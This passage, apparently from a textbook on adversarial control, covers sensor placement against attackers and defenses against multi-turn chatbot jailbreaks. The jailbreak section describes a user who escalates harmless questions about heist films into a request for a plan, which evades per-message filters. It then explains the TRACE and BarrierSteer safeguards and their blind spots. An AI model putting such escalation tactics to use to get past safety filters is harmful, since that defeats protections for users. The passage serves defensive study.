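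Deterrence is not always the defender's best outcome in this model, because Lin and colleagues give the defender a positive payoff for a detected attack and zero if no attack happens. If the owner gains 1 from catching the thief and loses 1 from an undetected theft, the equal split is worth 0.3 on average. That is better than the zero from deterrence, so the owner would deliberately leave the vault tempting. If the owner loses 10 from an undetected theft, the equal split is worth −2.85 and deterrence is clearly better.

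When a route passes several sensors, the logarithms of the chances of escaping each one add up, as they do for an attack that ends at the first alarm. An attacker who can see the sensors can therefore find the best route with a shortest-path algorithm. Choosing the best sensor placement is much harder for the defender. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

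Lin and colleagues tested two approximate methods on 3,500 small cases. The first, a greedy method that added one sensor at a time, fell short of the best placement by an average of 43% of the possible range of payoffs. It can stop too early because a sensor on one of two routes to a target gains nothing while the attacker can use the other. The second method started with too many sensors, removed the least useful ones and then tried improvements. Its average shortfall was 3.6%, though it was 48% in the worst case.

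A defender can also use the attacker's calculations to look for weak points. For example, a warehouse manager can solve the linear program for the least detectable attack to find out how large a loss could go almost unnoticed.

### A safety barrier for conversations

An attacker can also get around a chatbot's safeguards by reaching a harmful answer through a series of harmless-looking messages. In one example, a user asks about the appeal of heist films, then about the plots of famous ones, and finally for a plan based on the strategies in the earlier answers. A filter that checks one message at a time may not detect the attack until the chatbot has given the harmful answer.

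Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat the conversation as a dynamical system. (A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model give answers that it is supposed to refuse.) A program first turns each message into a list of numbers $u_k$, and a neural network then updates a state that summarises the conversation:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k).$$

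A second network learns to predict the chatbot's replies from this state, so the state has to record whatever influences those replies. A third network predicts how a judge would score the next reply for safety, given the conversation so far and the user's new message. Its output $h(x_{k-1},u_k)$ is the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the most likely safe score. If $h$ is zero or more, the filter blocks the message before it reaches the chatbot.

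The idea of a *barrier function* comes from the control of robots and vehicles. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing by braking. A barrier has to keep the car out of that position, as well as away from the wall. For a conversation, the barrier function is

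$$\phi(x) = \max_{u}\, h(x,u) + \eta,$$

where the maximum covers every plausible next message and $\eta$ is now a safety margin. If $\phi$ is negative, none of those messages should produce a harmful reply. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if this holds at every turn and continues to hold after every plausible message.

Nobody can check every plausible message, so *TRACE* assumes that the messages in its training attacks are the worst ones possible. The guarantee depends on this assumption and on the accuracy of the networks. According to *TRACE*, the training conversations came from four attack methods used against GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. A fifth method might well find worse messages. *TRACE* also applies the filter to a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose replies may follow different dynamics.

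The margin $\eta$ acts as a trade-off weight, since a larger margin stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Hu and colleagues report that their method balances safety, helpfulness and unnecessary refusals better than safety training, steering by prompts or lightweight filters. Even so, small error rates add up over a conversation. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless message, independently of the others, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

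The definition of $h$ makes the filter somewhat cautious even without a margin. Suppose the judge uses a five-point scale on which only the top score counts as unsafe. If the network gives that score a probability of 40% and the others 20%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the filter blocks the message, although the reply would probably be safe.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) places the barrier inside the language model. It moves the model's internal states towards a region it has learned to classify as safe, instead of blocking the message. Replacing the region's curved boundaries with flat ones more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, from 0.86 to 2.89. Using the barrier only to decide when to apply a fixed correction was also much less effective. The paper leaves adaptive attacks, and a finer balance between safety, usefulness and refusals, to future work.

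### What the defender has to assume

The min-max form of adversarial training assumes that the defender moves first, which is realistic for a model already in public use. In the room example, the order doesn't matter because the controller's corrections and the attacker's pushes add together, and each side's best reply is the same whoever goes first.

When a defender places sensors, the outcome depends heavily on who moves first and what the attacker can observe. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two routes lead to two different targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, while a detected one is worth −1 and 1. If the attacker sees the sensor, it uses the other route and the defender gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by tossing a coin and hides the result, each route is worth 1 to the attacker on average,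 so it attacks both. One attack is detected and the other isn't, so the defender's payoffs of 1 and −1 add up to 0.

The defender can randomise its placement and announce the probabilities in advance. Lin and colleagues prove that committing publicly to the best probabilities is at least as good for the defender as choosing at the same time as the attacker, provided that an attacker with equally good options picks the one the defender prefers. But randomising gains nothing if the attacker discovers the actual placement before acting.

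Hiding the placement also makes the attacker's exact calculation NP-hard, but this gives the defender little extra protection. In small networks, an approximate method found a best attack against a randomised defence in 992 of 1,000 cases. The defender is protected because the attacker doesn't know where the sensors are. An attacker who doesn't know the system well is at a similar disadvantage. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) shows that how stealthy such an attacker can be depends on how accurately they know the system.

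Defenders rarely know the attacker's costs. In the room example, a controller designed for $\lambda = 2$ keeps the deviations bounded against any attacker whose weight is above 1.5. If the true weight is 1.25, the attacker can make the deviations grow without limit. A cautious defender would therefore plan for a lower weight than seems likely and accept a somewhat higher cost in normal operation.

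Even a defender who knows $\lambda$ may not want the solution of the minimax game. The game subtracts the attacker's penalty for detectability from the defender's cost, so it counts easier detection as a gain for the defender. That makes sense only if the defender can use the evidence. At $\lambda = 1.25$, a defender who cares only about the temperature and the heating should correct by 3 degrees an hour for each degree of deviation, rather than the game's 2.24. This reduces the average cost under attack from 3.35 to 2.50.

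Deterrence is just as sensitive to wrong estimates. If the vault is worth 5 to the thief instead of 3, a detection probability of 78% no longer deters the thief, whose expected payoff rises from −0.12 to 0.32. The owner would need to raise that probability above 83%.
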